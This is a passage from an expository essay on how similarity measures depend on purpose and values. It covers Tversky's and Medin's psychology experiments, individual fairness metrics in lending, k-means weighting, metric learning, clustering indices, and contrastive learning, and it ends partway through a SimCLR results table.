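People's judgments also depend on whether they are asked about similarity or difference. Practitioners who subtract cosine similarity from 1 to get a distance assume that the most similar pair is also the least different, which is often true of people's judgments. When Tversky collected ratings of both kinds for 21 pairs of countries, the correlation between them was −0.98. But he also constructed 20 sets in which students had to choose between a well-known pair of countries and a more obscure one. In one set, 67% of the students asked for the more similar pair chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, and 70% of those asked for the more different pair also chose the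 two Germanys. The students knew more about the Germanys, so they could think of more shared features and more distinctive ones. Tversky inferred that they gave the shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference.

### The company an object keeps

Tversky's best-known claim is that the similarity of two objects depends on the other objects under consideration. He showed 100 students a drawing of a face with a neutral expression and asked which of three other faces was most like it. All the students saw the same frowning face and the same smiling face. The third face was smiling for half the students and frowning for the rest.

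He did the same with countries, asking which was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Tversky explained this by the diagnosticity principle, which says that people mentally sort the objects into groups and then give more weight to the features that separate the groups. With Poland on the list, the obvious division in the 1970s was between communist and non-communist countries, which puts Austria with Sweden. With Norway on the list instead, Sweden and Norway form a Nordic group, which leaves Austria with Hungary.

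| Options | Frowning or Sweden | Smiling or Hungary | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, third face smiling | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Faces, third face frowning | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| Countries, third country Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Countries, third country Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Part of this has a simpler explanation. People who think that Austria resembles the Nordic countries can choose only Sweden in the first case, but Sweden or Norway in the second. Sweden then loses votes even if nobody's sense of similarity has changed. The combined share for Sweden and Norway is 40%, compared with 49% for Sweden alone in the first case, so this substitution could account for 26 of the 35 points that Sweden lost. It explains less of the result for faces, where the total for frowning faces falls from 44% to 20%.

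Asking people to rank the options removes the problem, because adding a second Nordic country gives nobody a reason to rank Sweden below Hungary. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated both experiments with Dutch students and American online workers, about 850 people in all for the similarity questions. They registered their plans in advance and replaced countries that no longer existed. When people chose a single option, the results showed the pattern Tversky had reported, but more weakly. When people ranked the options, the average effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one of the four samples, however, online workers who saw the faces still ranked the frowning face above the smiling one 17.5 percentage points more often when the third face was smiling. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an online atlas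 of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

People did reliably change how they grouped the same objects. In both samples that sorted faces, most participants put the neutral face with the frowning one when the set had two smiling faces, and with the smiling one when it had two frowning faces. In each of the two samples that sorted countries, replacing one country shifted the groups as expected in 19 of the 20 sets. So the third object clearly affects how people cluster, but its effect on their similarity judgments is doubtful. Similarly, in k-means, adding an object can move a centroid and change the groups without changing the distances between the original objects.

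Tversky also found an effect that substitution cannot explain, because it appeared in ratings instead of choices. Students rated neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland, as more similar when the list also contained pairs from the Americas than when every pair was European. He reasoned that being European does not distinguish any country in an all-European list, so people give it no weight there. Min-max scaling also depends on the rest of the data, but only as a side effect of its formula, whereas the students seem to have adjusted to what the list was about.

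### How a comparison selects its own respects

In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) take seriously Goodman's demand that anyone who calls two things similar say in what respect. But they argue that the act of comparing the two things largely determines those respects, in ways psychologists can predict.

Their first experiment used drawings that people could read in two ways. One drawing showed an object with either three or four prongs, depending on whether a bump at the end counted as one. The researchers paired it with a clearly three-pronged object for some participants and a clearly four-pronged one for others, and asked for similarities and differences. People tended to see the ambiguous object as having the same number of prongs as its partner. Over 17 such sets, the 24 participants described the ambiguous drawing in line with its partner an average of 15.75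 times per set, and against it 4.86 times. They did this even when listing differences, such as that the fourth prong of one object was bent. A model like Tversky's, which begins with a fixed list of features for each object, does not allow for features that depend on what the object is next to.

The properties people associate with a concept also depend on what they compare it with. When the researchers informally asked people to list the properties of candy bars, nobody mentioned that cinemas sell them, yet this was by far the most common answer when people compared candy bars with popcorn. Word order also had a small effect. Students asked how similar dogs are to cows were more likely to mention that both live on farms than students asked how similar cows are to dogs.

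In a third experiment, 63 students rated pairs of words from 1 to 9, either one pair at a time or two pairs together. The similarity of black and white was 2.2 when the pair appeared alone, and 4.0 when students were also comparing black with red. Seen alone, black and white are opposites. Next to red, they are also two colours without a hue. For a few sets of words the ranking itself reversed:

| Pair | Rated separately | Rated together |
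|---|---|---|
| Sunrise and sunset | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Sunrise and sunbeam | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Skin and bark | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Skin and hair | 4.7 | 5.5 |

Medin and colleagues also describe experiments in which how much one match added to similarity depended on the other matches. Scenes made up of shapes can match in attributes, such as both containing triangles, or in relations, such as both containing two identical shapes. If two scenes already matched mostly in attributes, another matching attribute increased their similarity more than another matching relation did, and the reverse held if they matched mostly in relations. No fixed set of weights w in the weighted Euclidean formula can produce this, because a feature's weight would have to change with how the objects compare on other features.

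Goodman had called similarity a chameleon. "Respects for Similarity" (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) instead calls it "two yoked chameleons", because the two things being compared constrain each other. The paper also argues that Goodman overlooked why people make vague comparisons. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal called a quagga is similar to a zebra can guess that it has hooves, even if nobody has said how the two are similar. The paper acknowledges that it has no data on this example, but it is a reasonable explanation of why people find overall similarity useful.

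These results complicate the claim that weights reflect what is important to someone. People's weights do vary, but seeing the word "sunbeam" on the screen can lead a participant to rate sunset as closer to sunrise without changing the participant's purposes or moral views. A program trained to copy such ratings may also copy accidental effects of how the researchers presented the words. However, participants in these experiments compared the items only because a psychologist asked them to. Having a purpose can change similarity judgments considerably. Medin and colleagues cite work by Lawrence Barsalou in which people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar if they were thinking of them as pets.

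### People who work with trees

Comparing occupations is a better way to test whether people's purposes affect how they judge similarity, because people in different jobs do different things with the same objects. *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts* (Medin, Lynch and colleagues, 1997) compared taxonomists, landscape workers and park maintenance workers in the Chicago area. All of them knew the local trees well and sorted the same species into groups.

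Of the three occupations, landscapers grouped the trees most differently. They sorted trees by what people could do with them, putting together those that suit a street, for example, or those that nobody would want to plant. Taxonomists and maintenance workers both relied on the form of the trees but weighted particular features differently. A single botanical description of each tree would therefore have been enough to account for how these two occupations sorted, but not for how landscapers did.

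The researchers then asked which other trees were likely to share a biological property, such as a disease, with a given tree. The taxonomists and maintenance workers reasoned in line with their own groupings of the trees, but the landscapers set aside their practical groups when the question was about biology. They evidently knew that two trees can suit the same street and have little else in common. The genus, the level of "oak" or "maple", had a special status throughout the study, which suggests that some groups of trees are hard to miss whatever one's job.

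The study is good evidence that similarity judgments depend on purpose, but only to a degree. The same landscapers could weight features one way for planting and another way for disease, and neither weighting would be simply wrong. But when the aim was to predict a property of the trees, people relied on more similar groupings, as Quine would have expected. The study can't fully separate the effects of purpose and knowledge, because taxonomists and park workers differ in education as well as in their jobs. Culture also matters, but US bird experts, US undergraduates and Itza' Maya people sort birds in considerably similar ways, with some systematic differences.

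Expertise also affects which trees people regard as the best examples of a tree. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 species. Neither group's ratings fitted the common theory that the best example of a category is its most average member, the one most similar to the rest. Novices favoured trees they had heard of, while experts favoured tall trees and marked down weedy ones. "Weedy" expresses disapproval as well as describing a tree, so the experts' judgments of which trees are typical depended partly on their standard for a good tree. That standard is horticultural, and people with opposed politics can agree on which trees are weeds.

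### Similar people, similar outcomes

Judging which people are alike is different when something they want depends on the answer. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the principle of individual fairness a mathematical form. Let M be a program that gives each person x a probability of each possible outcome. It is individually fair if, for every two people x and y,

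$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)$$

Here d measures how different the two people are for the purposes of the decision, and D measures how differently the program treats them. If the program's only outputs are yes and no, D can be the difference between their chances of a yes. The smaller d is, the closer their chances must be.

Suppose Ana and Ben each apply to a bank for a loan. Ana earns £45,000 a year and has always worked. Ben earns £40,000 and spent six of the last ten years caring for a parent. The bank calculates the distance d between two applicants by adding 0.01 for every £1,000 of difference in their incomes and 0.1 for every year of difference in their time out of work, so d for Ana and Ben is 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65. The bank's program gives Ana a 90% chance of a loan and Ben a 30% chance.

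| Features in d | Distance between Ana and Ben | Largest difference allowed | Is 90% against 30% fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and time out of work | 0.65 | 65 points | Yes |
| Income only | 0.05 | 5 points | No |

If the bank drops time out of work from d and leaves Ana's chance at 90%, it has to raise Ben's to at least 85%. The only change is to the list of differences that may justify unequal treatment; the applicants and the program are the same. Like the insurer with its claims data, the bank cannot learn from its records whether it is fair to give someone a lower chance because they took time out of work to look after a parent.

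The condition limits how differently the program may treat two people, but doesn't require it to treat them differently. A bank that refused every applicant would satisfy it for any d. Adding a feature to d with a positive weight can therefore relax the condition but not tighten it, and the reverse holds for removing one.

Dwork and her co-authors' mathematics takes the similarity metric d as given, but they say that finding d is among the hardest parts of their approach. Ideally, d would capture the truth about which people are similar for the task. Failing that, they want it to be the best approximation that society can agree on, and open to public discussion. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it.

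Even a bank that knows which qualities should count usually cannot observe them. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision should rest on from the features that stand in for them in the data. A university may care about intelligence or self-discipline but have only test scores and school grades. The bank cares about reliability, and its records contain years of employment. If the features track the qualities equally well for everyone, people who are close in the data are also close in those qualities, and a distance computed from the data is adequate. Friedler and her co-authors call this assumption "what you see is what you get".

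The alternative they describe is "we're all equal", the assumption that social groups do not differ in the qualities that matter for the decision, so any group differences in the data come from how the features were produced. For example, carers as a group might be just as reliable as other people but have shorter employment records because they spent time caring for someone. Someone who believes this should not trust a distance between people calculated from those records. The data cannot show which assumption is right, because they do not contain the underlying qualities. The question is partly factual, and better measurement could reduce the uncertainty. Until it is settled, people have to act on one assumption or the other, and many would choose by asking which mistake would do more harm.

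### Asking people for the metric

Several researchers have tried to obtain d by asking people. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2020) works out how few questions would be enough. She assumes a "human fairness arbiter" who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter would find it hard to say that two applicants are exactly 0.65 apart, but could more easily say which of two applicants is more like a third. Her method uses such comparisons to rank everyone by closeness to a few representative people, and only occasionally asks for numbers. It also tries to avoid overestimating distances, because that would permit unequal treatment the arbiter considers unfair, while underestimating them only makes the program more cautious than necessary.

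Her results are theorems about an ideal arbiter, so they do not show how real people would answer. Tversky's and Medin's experiments give some reason for concern. If the order of two countries affects how similar they seem, the order of two applicants might too, and individual fairness allows only one limit per pair. An arbiter's answer about one applicant might also depend on which others were shown.

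In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2021) ask people only whether a particular pair of individuals should receive the same treatment, or whether one should do at least as well as the other. They then train the most accurate program that respects the answers, without assuming that people have a consistent metric in mind. In a small study, they put such questions to 43 undergraduates, using records of criminal defendants from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The students differed widely in how much equal treatment they demanded. Respecting nearly all of a student's answers reduced the program's accuracy only a little for some students but considerably for others.

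Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) also collected judgments about COMPAS records, but used them to fit distance measures. The fitted measures matched people's answers better than plain Euclidean distance did. This shows that the answers had some pattern, but not that the pattern is fair.

A 2018 survey by Grgić-Hlača and co-authors gives a better idea of why people disagree. They asked 576 people which features a program may fairly use to predict reoffending, which amounts to asking what belongs in d. They also asked about eight properties of each feature, including whether it is relevant, whether the information is reliable and whether the person had any choice about it. Respondents disagreed considerably about which features were fair, but the researchers could predict with more than 85% accuracy whether someone would call a feature fair from that person's answers about the eight properties.

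Some of those disagreements are about facts, such as whether a defendant's family history predicts reoffending, and evidence could settle them. But two people can agree that family history predicts reoffending and that nobody chooses their family, and still disagree about whether a court may use it. The weight given to family history then depends on a moral judgment, as value-dependence requires.

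### Fleisher's objection

The philosopher Will Fleisher argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021) that the condition cannot be a definition of fairness, partly because building the metric already requires moral judgments. To know that Ana and Ben are similar in the relevant sense, we need to know whether caring for a parent should count against a borrower, which is the fairness question we wanted to answer. The legal scholar Peter Westen made a related complaint about the law in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that a judge cannot apply the rule "treat like cases alike" without another rule for deciding which cases are alike.

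Defenders of individual fairness can accept much of this. Dwork and her co-authors never claimed that their formula produces the metric, and they ask for the metric to be public, which invites the argument that Fleisher says must take place. The formula also lets people challenge inconsistent decisions. Once a bank has published a distance that ignores time out of work, Ben can show, without persuading anyone of a theory of justice, that a 60-point difference breaks the bank's own rule. This reply defends individual fairness as a test of consistency, but not as a definition of fairness, which is what Fleisher criticized.

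Another possible reply is that people can judge cases without a theory, as they can recognize an ungrammatical sentence without knowing the rule it breaks. If so, a researcher could learn the metric from judgments about pairs, and nobody would have to state the moral principle first. But those judgments would still be moral, only less explicit, and Fleisher warns that a metric learned this way may reproduce people's implicit biases. If the arbiters unconsciously regard carers as less serious about work, the distance between Ana and Ben will grow, and the program will be free to treat them more differently. This is the clearest way a value could be "smuggled" into a similarity measure, since the arbiters themselves might reject the value if they noticed it.

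Fleisher also doubts that a suitable metric exists for many decisions, because some of the values involved have no common scale. Morreau raised a similar doubt about respects of similarity in general. Jung and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because it doesn't need a distance between every two people. Those who cannot say how six years of caring compare with £5,000 of income can leave out Ana and Ben and judge only the pairs they feel sure about. The program then has no instructions about Ana and Ben, and whatever it learned from past loans will determine how differently it treats them.

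## Experiments that change the measure and keep the data

Studies of people cannot easily isolate the effect of a weighting, because a new question or display may change several things in a person's mind at once. With a clustering program, an analyst can keep the objects and the algorithm the same, change only the similarity measure, and check whether the groups change.

### Four points, two groupings

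K-means tries to make the within-cluster sum of squares as small as possible. This is the total squared distance from each object to the centroid of its group:

$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x\in C_k}\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2$$

K is the number of groups, C_k is one of the groups, and μ_k is its centroid.

The points (0,0), (0,3), (4,0) and (4,3) are the corners of a rectangle and can be divided into two groups in seven ways. Splitting left from right gives centroids at (0,1.5) and (4,1.5). Every point is 1.5 from its centroid, so J = 4 × 1.5² = 9. Splitting top from bottom gives centroids at (2,0) and (2,3). Every point is 2 from its centroid, so J = 4 × 2² = 16. The left-right split has the lowest J of the seven.

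If a change of units halves the first feature, the left-right split still has a J of 9, but the top-bottom split's J falls to 4, making it the preferred split.

| First feature multiplied by | J, left-right | J, top-bottom | Better split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 16 | Left-right |
| 0.75 | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4 | Top-bottom |

Automatic rescaling of the features doesn't help choose between the two splits. Min-max scaling turns the rectangle into a square, so the splits tie. The Mahalanobis distance, which sets its weights from the features' variances and correlations in the data, also produces a tie.

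The starting centroids can also change the result. If they start at (2,0) and (2,3), every corner of the original rectangle is already nearest to the centroid of its own row, so the centroids don't move and the program returns the worse split. Analysts therefore run k-means from several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest J. Otherwise, an experimenter could mistake an effect of the starting positions for an effect of the measure.

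### Wine, savings and social class

Kulis (2013), in *Metric Learning*, describes a real dataset with the same problem, made up of 13 chemical measurements of Italian wines from three classes. Nine measurements average between 0 and 10, three average between 10 and 100, and one averages 747. That last measurement dominates the Euclidean distance between two wines, and a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses this distance performs poorly. The Mahalanobis distance would prevent this, but Kulis argues that automatic scaling is generally not enough, because a feature can matter more in one application than in another.

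*Clustering strategy and method selection* (Hennig, 2015) describes a less obvious choice that affected a study of social strata by Hennig and a colleague, Liao. They wanted proportional differences to count, so that incomes of $2 million and $4 million would be about as far apart as $20,000 and $40,000. Taking logarithms achieves this, but some people had no savings, and zero has no logarithm. The usual solution is to add a constant c to everyone's savings first.

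With c = 1, the distance between savings of $0 and $100 is 4.6, while the distance between $100 and $500 is 1.6. With c = 50, they are 1.1 and 1.3. Clustering methods tend to place cluster boundaries at gaps, and hardly anyone in the data had savings between $0 and $100. With c = 1, many methods would therefore put the people without savings in a group of their own, whatever their income, education or housing. Hennig and Liao chose 50 because they thought having no savings was not essentially different from having a few hundred dollars. Hennig concedes that this reasoning may seem very subjective, but replies that nobody has a better justification for a default such as 1.

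A researcher who wanted to know which households could pay for an urgent repair might prefer the larger gap. She and Hennig could agree about politics and every fact in the data and still want different values of c.

The choice of variables matters even more because, as Hennig points out, changing the variables changes what the clusters mean. Marx defined classes by who owns the means of production, while other theorists use occupation, education, wealth or patterns of contact. A program that selected whichever variables produced the neatest groups might drop income because it correlates with savings. Hennig objects that income is part of what he means by social position, so its correlation with savings is a finding about society and no reason to leave income out. Politics may influence which definition of class a researcher prefers, but some of the disagreement is over explanatory questions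 that evidence bears on, such as whether ownership or education better predicts how people live.

Even after the distances are fixed, the grouping method is a further choice, as in Kleinberg's theorem. *Clustering* (2018) gives the example of many closely spaced points along a long line. If every pair of neighbours has to share a group, all the points belong together. If all members of a group have to be similar, the line has to be split because its ends are far apart. Single linkage follows the first rule, and k-means is closer to the second.

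### Learning the weights from examples

Xing, Jordan and colleagues (2002), in *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information*, start from the observation that data can often form clusters in many plausible ways. If k-means found groups that meant nothing to the user, the user could only adjust the metric by hand until the groups looked better. They proposed that users instead give examples of similar pairs and, if they wish, dissimilar ones, from which a program works out the weights. This was an early example of metric learning. The distance has the form

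$$d_M(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^{T}M(x-y)}$$

where M is a square table of numbers with one row and one column for each feature. If M has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this is Euclidean distance. Other positive numbers on the diagonal act as weights on the features. Numbers off the diagonal let combinations of features count, such as being heavy for one's height. M also has to be positive semidefinite, which means that no squared distance can be negative.

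Let S be the set of pairs marked similar and D the set marked dissimilar. In the version that Kulis gives, the program solves

$$\min_{M\succeq 0}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in S} d_M(x,y)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{(x,y)\in D} d_M(x,y)\ge 1$$

The method pulls similar pairs as close together as it can while keeping the total distance between dissimilar pairs above a minimum. Without the second condition, it could make every distance zero.

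Suppose a user marks (0,0) and (4,0) as similar, and the program treats the other five pairs of corners as dissimilar. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights on the two features.

1. The squared distance between the marked points is 16w₁. Its smallest possible value is zero, which requires w₁ = 0. The off-diagonal entries of M must then be zero too, because otherwise some squared distance would be negative.
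2. Two of the other five pairs differ only in the second feature, two differ in both, and one differs only in the first. With w₁ = 0, their distances add up to 12√w₂. The condition therefore requires w₂ to be at least 1/144.
3. With w₂ = 1/144, the top-bottom split has a J of 0 and the left-right split has a J of about 0.06, so k-means now splits top from bottom.

If the user marks (0,0) and (0,3) instead, the second feature gets a weight of zero and the points are split into left and right groups. A single judgment about one pair therefore determines how all four points are grouped, even if the user never thinks about features or weights.

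Marking a pair of opposite corners works less well. The learned distance between (0,0) and (4,3) is then zero, but k-means also puts a third corner in their group. Dividing the corners along the diagonals would not improve the result, because the two diagonal groups have the same centroid whatever M is.

Someone who wanted the diagonal groups could get them by inventing a third feature, with a value of 5 for (0,0) and (4,3) and 0 for the other two corners. This feature resembles "first if and only if white" in the duck example, since it records whether the first two features match (both low or both high). With all three features weighted equally, the diagonal split has a J of 25 and every other split has at least 33.

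In *On Irrelevance of Attributes in Flexible Prediction*, Klopotek and Matuszewski (2020) describe an experiment in which they started with fewer than ten yes-or-no attributes relevant to a diagnostic task and added every attribute that "and", "or" and "not" could produce from them. Their clustering program then grouped objects together only if their records were identical, much as one would expect from the ugly duckling theorem. Since different weights on these attributes would produce different hierarchies of classes, Klopotek and Matuszewski conclude that people gain real knowledge from a clustering only if they set the weights before seeing the data.

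Even if we accept their advice, Xing's method is useful to someone who wants photographs sorted in a particular way, because she can keep marking pairs until the program sorts them that way. But if she marks pairs until the groups match her theory, the match is not evidence for the theory.

### What the learned measures improved

Xing and colleagues report that learned metrics significantly improved clustering. Bar-Hillel, Hertz and colleagues repeated Xing's experimental design on six standard datasets, including the wines, in *Learning a Mahalanobis Metric from Equivalence Constraints* (2005). Three of the conditions used the same algorithm, a version of k-means that always keeps marked pairs together, and differed only in the measure. One used Euclidean distance, another used the metric from Xing's method, and the third used a metric from Relevant Component Analysis, a new method that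 gives less weight to directions in which similar objects vary.

The researchers averaged the results over 20 random selections of similar pairs. Learning a metric from the pairs generally improved the groups much more than only requiring paired objects to stay in the same group. The new method did about as well as Xing's and needed far less computation. On photographs of faces, each described by 60 numbers, Xing's method failed to find a solution and did no better than chance.

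These experiments are good evidence that the measure affects the result, since the data and the algorithm stayed the same. The results "improved" in the sense that they came closer to the datasets' existing classes, which also supplied the similar pairs. The experiments therefore show that examples of a desired grouping help a program reproduce it, but not that it is the only good grouping. Bar-Hillel and colleagues note that someone searching a collection of faces may want other pictures of the same person or other faces with the same expression, and that one fixed metric is unlikely to suit both searches.

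The examples need not always come from human judgments. In another experiment, the researchers used 130 clips from an indoor surveillance camera, each showing one person. The program treated all the images in a clip as similar and learned to discount changes in lighting. It then found more images of the same person among each image's nearest neighbours. Nobody had compared any pairs, but the designers had decided that the person mattered and the lighting did not, whereas someone studying the building's lamps would have wanted the opposite.

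Later methods changed what the program optimizes. Large Margin Nearest Neighbours requires each object to be close to a few neighbours with the same label rather than to every object with that label. Information-Theoretic Metric Learning keeps the learned distance as near as possible to a starting distance, usually Euclidean. Both still depend on a default distance. According to *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (2013), the first is very sensitive to how well Euclidean distance picks out the relevant neighbours, and the second's starting distance can have an important influence on its result. For images and text, embeddings from neural networks have since largely replaced the table M, but designers still decide which inputs should end up close together.

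### Indices that disagree about agreement

A researcher who wants to report how much a new measure changed the groups has to compare two groupings of the same objects. That comparison requires another similarity measure, which raises the same problem.

The Rand index is the proportion of pairs of objects on which two groupings agree, either by putting both objects together or by separating them. The left-right and top-bottom splits agree on only two of the six pairs of corners, the diagonal pairs, which both splits separate, so their Rand index is 0.33. The adjusted Rand index corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and here it is −0.5, which means the splits agree less than they would by chance. Mutual information measures how much knowing an object's group in one grouping helps predict its group in the other, and here it is zero, which means the two splits are unrelated.

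Indices can also disagree about which of two results is better. Suppose 80 of a hospital's 100 patients have a common disease, 10 have one rare disease and 10 have another. One program merges the two rare diseases into a group of 20. A second program keeps all three diseases apart but puts 3 of the 80 common cases in a separate group. The table compares each result with the true diagnoses. The third index rescales mutual information so that identical groupings score 1. The fourth, variation of information, adds up the uncertainty that remains about each grouping when the other is known, in bits, so lower is better.

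| Index | Rare diseases merged | Common disease split | Closer to the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand | 0.98 | 0.95 | Merged |
| Adjusted Rand | 0.95 | 0.90 | Merged |
| Normalized mutual information | 0.88 | 0.91 | Split |
| Variation of information | 0.20 | 0.18 | Split |

Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, traces such disagreements to weights. Indices that count pairs give every pair the same weight, so large groups dominate because they contain most of the pairs. Splitting off 3 of the 80 patients separates 231 pairs that belong together, whereas merging the rare diseases joins only 100 pairs that don't. Mutual information is more sensitive to small groups. When two groupings A and B are nearly unrelated, it is approximately

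$$I(A;B)\approx\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{(p_{ij}-p_i\,p_j)^2}{p_i\,p_j}$$

where p_i and p_j are the shares of objects in group i of A and group j of B, and p_ij is the share in both. The product p_i p_j is the overlap to expect if the groupings were unrelated. For two groups that each contain 10% of the patients, this is 0.01, and for two groups that each contain 80%, it is 0.64. A departure of the same size from the expected overlap therefore counts 64 times as much for the small groups.

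The metric learning experiments also involve a choice of this kind. For datasets with more than two classes, Bar-Hillel's team followed Xing's in changing the Rand index so that same-class pairs and different-class pairs carried equal total weight.

Gates treats the disagreement between indices as useful information about what each one emphasizes, but the hospital still has to choose an index. If the two rare diseases need different drugs, merging them could harm patients, while splitting the common disease may only create some extra paperwork. As with missed tumours and false alarms, the choice depends on how bad each mistake is. But if a librarian used the same indices to compare two ways of shelving books, the choice would probably have no moral content.

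### Judging a grouping by its use

Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson (2009), in *Clustering: Science or Art?*, ask whether any general scientific procedure can compare the quality of clustering algorithms. They think the main obstacle is that it is hard to evaluate an algorithm without knowing why the user wants clusters. In a later version of the paper, von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon argue that people should always study clustering in the context of its end-use. They think no algorithm can be best in every field, and instead propose a taxonomy of clustering problems so that researchers could evaluate similar applications in the same way.

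Hennig describes a study in which Morey and colleagues (1983) evaluated a clustering without assuming that they knew the true groups. They used social and behavioural variables to cluster 750 people who abused alcohol, then checked whether the groups also differed on variables not used in the clustering. They also randomly split the data in half, clustered each half and compared the results.

Checking whether two halves of the data produce the same groups seems to require no particular purpose, since anyone would want a grouping that does not depend on which cases were sampled. But this check cannot detect a bad weighting. If one measurement dominates the distances between wines, it will probably dominate them in both halves, so the groups will match. Checking whether the groups predict outside variables can detect a bad weighting, but someone has to decide which variables they ought to predict.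 A clinic might choose response to treatment, and an insurer might choose cost.

One could object that judging groupings by their use makes criticism too easy to avoid, since almost any grouping is useful for something. A shared taxonomy would partly answer this. A company that said it was dividing customers for advertising would have to pass the same tests as other companies with that aim, and could not invent a new aim after seeing its groups. It could still choose its aim at the start, so the proposal supports purpose-dependence but doesn't imply that the aim must be moral.

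### Groupings that survive a change of measure

Some groupings hardly depend on the weights. Suppose the two right-hand points of the rectangle were at (40,30) and (40,33) instead. With weights w₁ and w₂, separating the left-hand points from the right-hand points gives a J of 9w₂. Pairing the lower left point with the lower right, and the upper left with the upper right, gives 1600w₁ + 900w₂. The left-right split has the lowest J of any split into two groups, whatever the positive weights. Two analysts with different priorities would therefore find the same groups, as long as they used these two features. Adding an invented feature with a large enough weight could still change the groups.

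It is harder to say how often real data are like this. The benchmark studies that Hennig reviews mostly compare algorithms, not similarity measures. In one, Jain and colleagues (2004) ran 35 clustering algorithms on 12 datasets, then clustered the algorithms by how similar their results were and obtained five groups. This suggests that many algorithms behave alike, but the number of groups does not show how closely the algorithms in each group agreed. The researchers also had to choose a measure of agreement, and they used the Rand index.

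A grouping's sensitivity to the measure is weak evidence of whether moral values are involved. Changing the units of one chemical measurement can completely change the wine groups, and fixing that doesn't require a moral position. Conversely, suppose a city groups its households by income and distance from the nearest clinic to decide where to send a mobile nurse. The households might form two groups so distinct that they would stay the same under any weighting of those two features. Residents could still object that the city should have included disability, and the city could not answer them by showing that its groups were stable.

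## Experiments on what training puts into learned representations

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training changes step by step to lower a score called the loss. In this way the network can learn its own features from raw images or text. The finished network turns each input into an embedding, and nobody has decided how much one property counts relative to another, so it may seem that nobody needs to choose a similarity measure.

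The people who build the network still choose the data, any labels, the loss and the architecture (how the network's parts connect). They also choose a measure to apply to the finished vectors and, often, ways of altering the training examples. Researchers can change one of these choices at a time and see which inputs end up close together.

The effect of labels is the easiest to predict. A network can learn to separate dogs from cats without representing terriers and greyhounds differently, but it must represent them differently to name breeds. It is therefore more plausible that self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, could avoid choosing which differences matter.

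### Two versions of one photograph

Contrastive learning, a popular form of self-supervised learning, trains a network to recognize altered versions of the same example. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a version for images.

1. The program takes a batch of N photographs and makes two altered versions of each, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two versions of one photograph are a "positive pair".
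2. A network called the encoder turns each of the 2N versions into a vector h.
3. A smaller network, the projection head, turns h into another vector z.
4. The program computes the loss from the z vectors and adjusts both networks to lower it.
5. After training, users discard the projection head and keep h as the embedding.

For two versions i and j of one photograph, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

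This is a form of the InfoNCE loss, which *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) credits to a 2018 paper by Oord and co-authors. The function sim is cosine similarity. The numerator is large when i is similar to its partner j. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every version in the batch except i itself, so the fraction is the partner's share of the total. The negative logarithm is zero when that share is 1 and grows as the share falls. Training can lower the loss by moving i and j closer together or by moving other photographs away from i.

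The temperature τ determines how much more the most similar of those other photographs count than the rest. Suppose i has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its partner, 0.6 with a second photograph and 0 with a third. When τ is 0.5, the partner's share of the total is 53%, and the second photograph adds 3.3 times as much as the third. When τ is 0.1, the partner's share is 88%, and the second photograph adds about 400 times as much as the third.

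The formula does not test whether the two samples in a positive pair are alike. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020) lists as an assumption of the method that positive pairs are similar samples and should have similar representations. A designer who includes colour distortion has judged that a red car and the same car recoloured blue are alike. This designer marks millions of pairs as similar with one rule, whereas a user of Xing's metric learning method marks them one at a time. The rule also makes every other photograph in the batch a negative example, so the loss favours separating two photographs even if both show robins.

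*A Framework For Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning And Designing A New Approach* (2020) notes that SimCLR's projection head and cosine similarity together form a similarity measure with adjustable parameters. Contrastive learning therefore fits a similarity measure to examples of similar pairs that someone has chosen.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) advises designers to make sure that alterations preserve the meaning of the input. Rotating a handwritten digit slightly usually preserves its meaning, but rotating a 6 by half a turn makes it look like a 9. That change matters for reading postcodes, but not for identifying the pen used to write the digit.

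### Adding and removing alterations

Chen's team measured how the alterations affect the embedding. They trained the encoder on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories, without using the labels. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings. They also trained ordinary networks with the labels, using the same alterations. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the classifier and of the ordinary networks.

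| Strength of colour distortion | SimCLR | Network trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| 1/4 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
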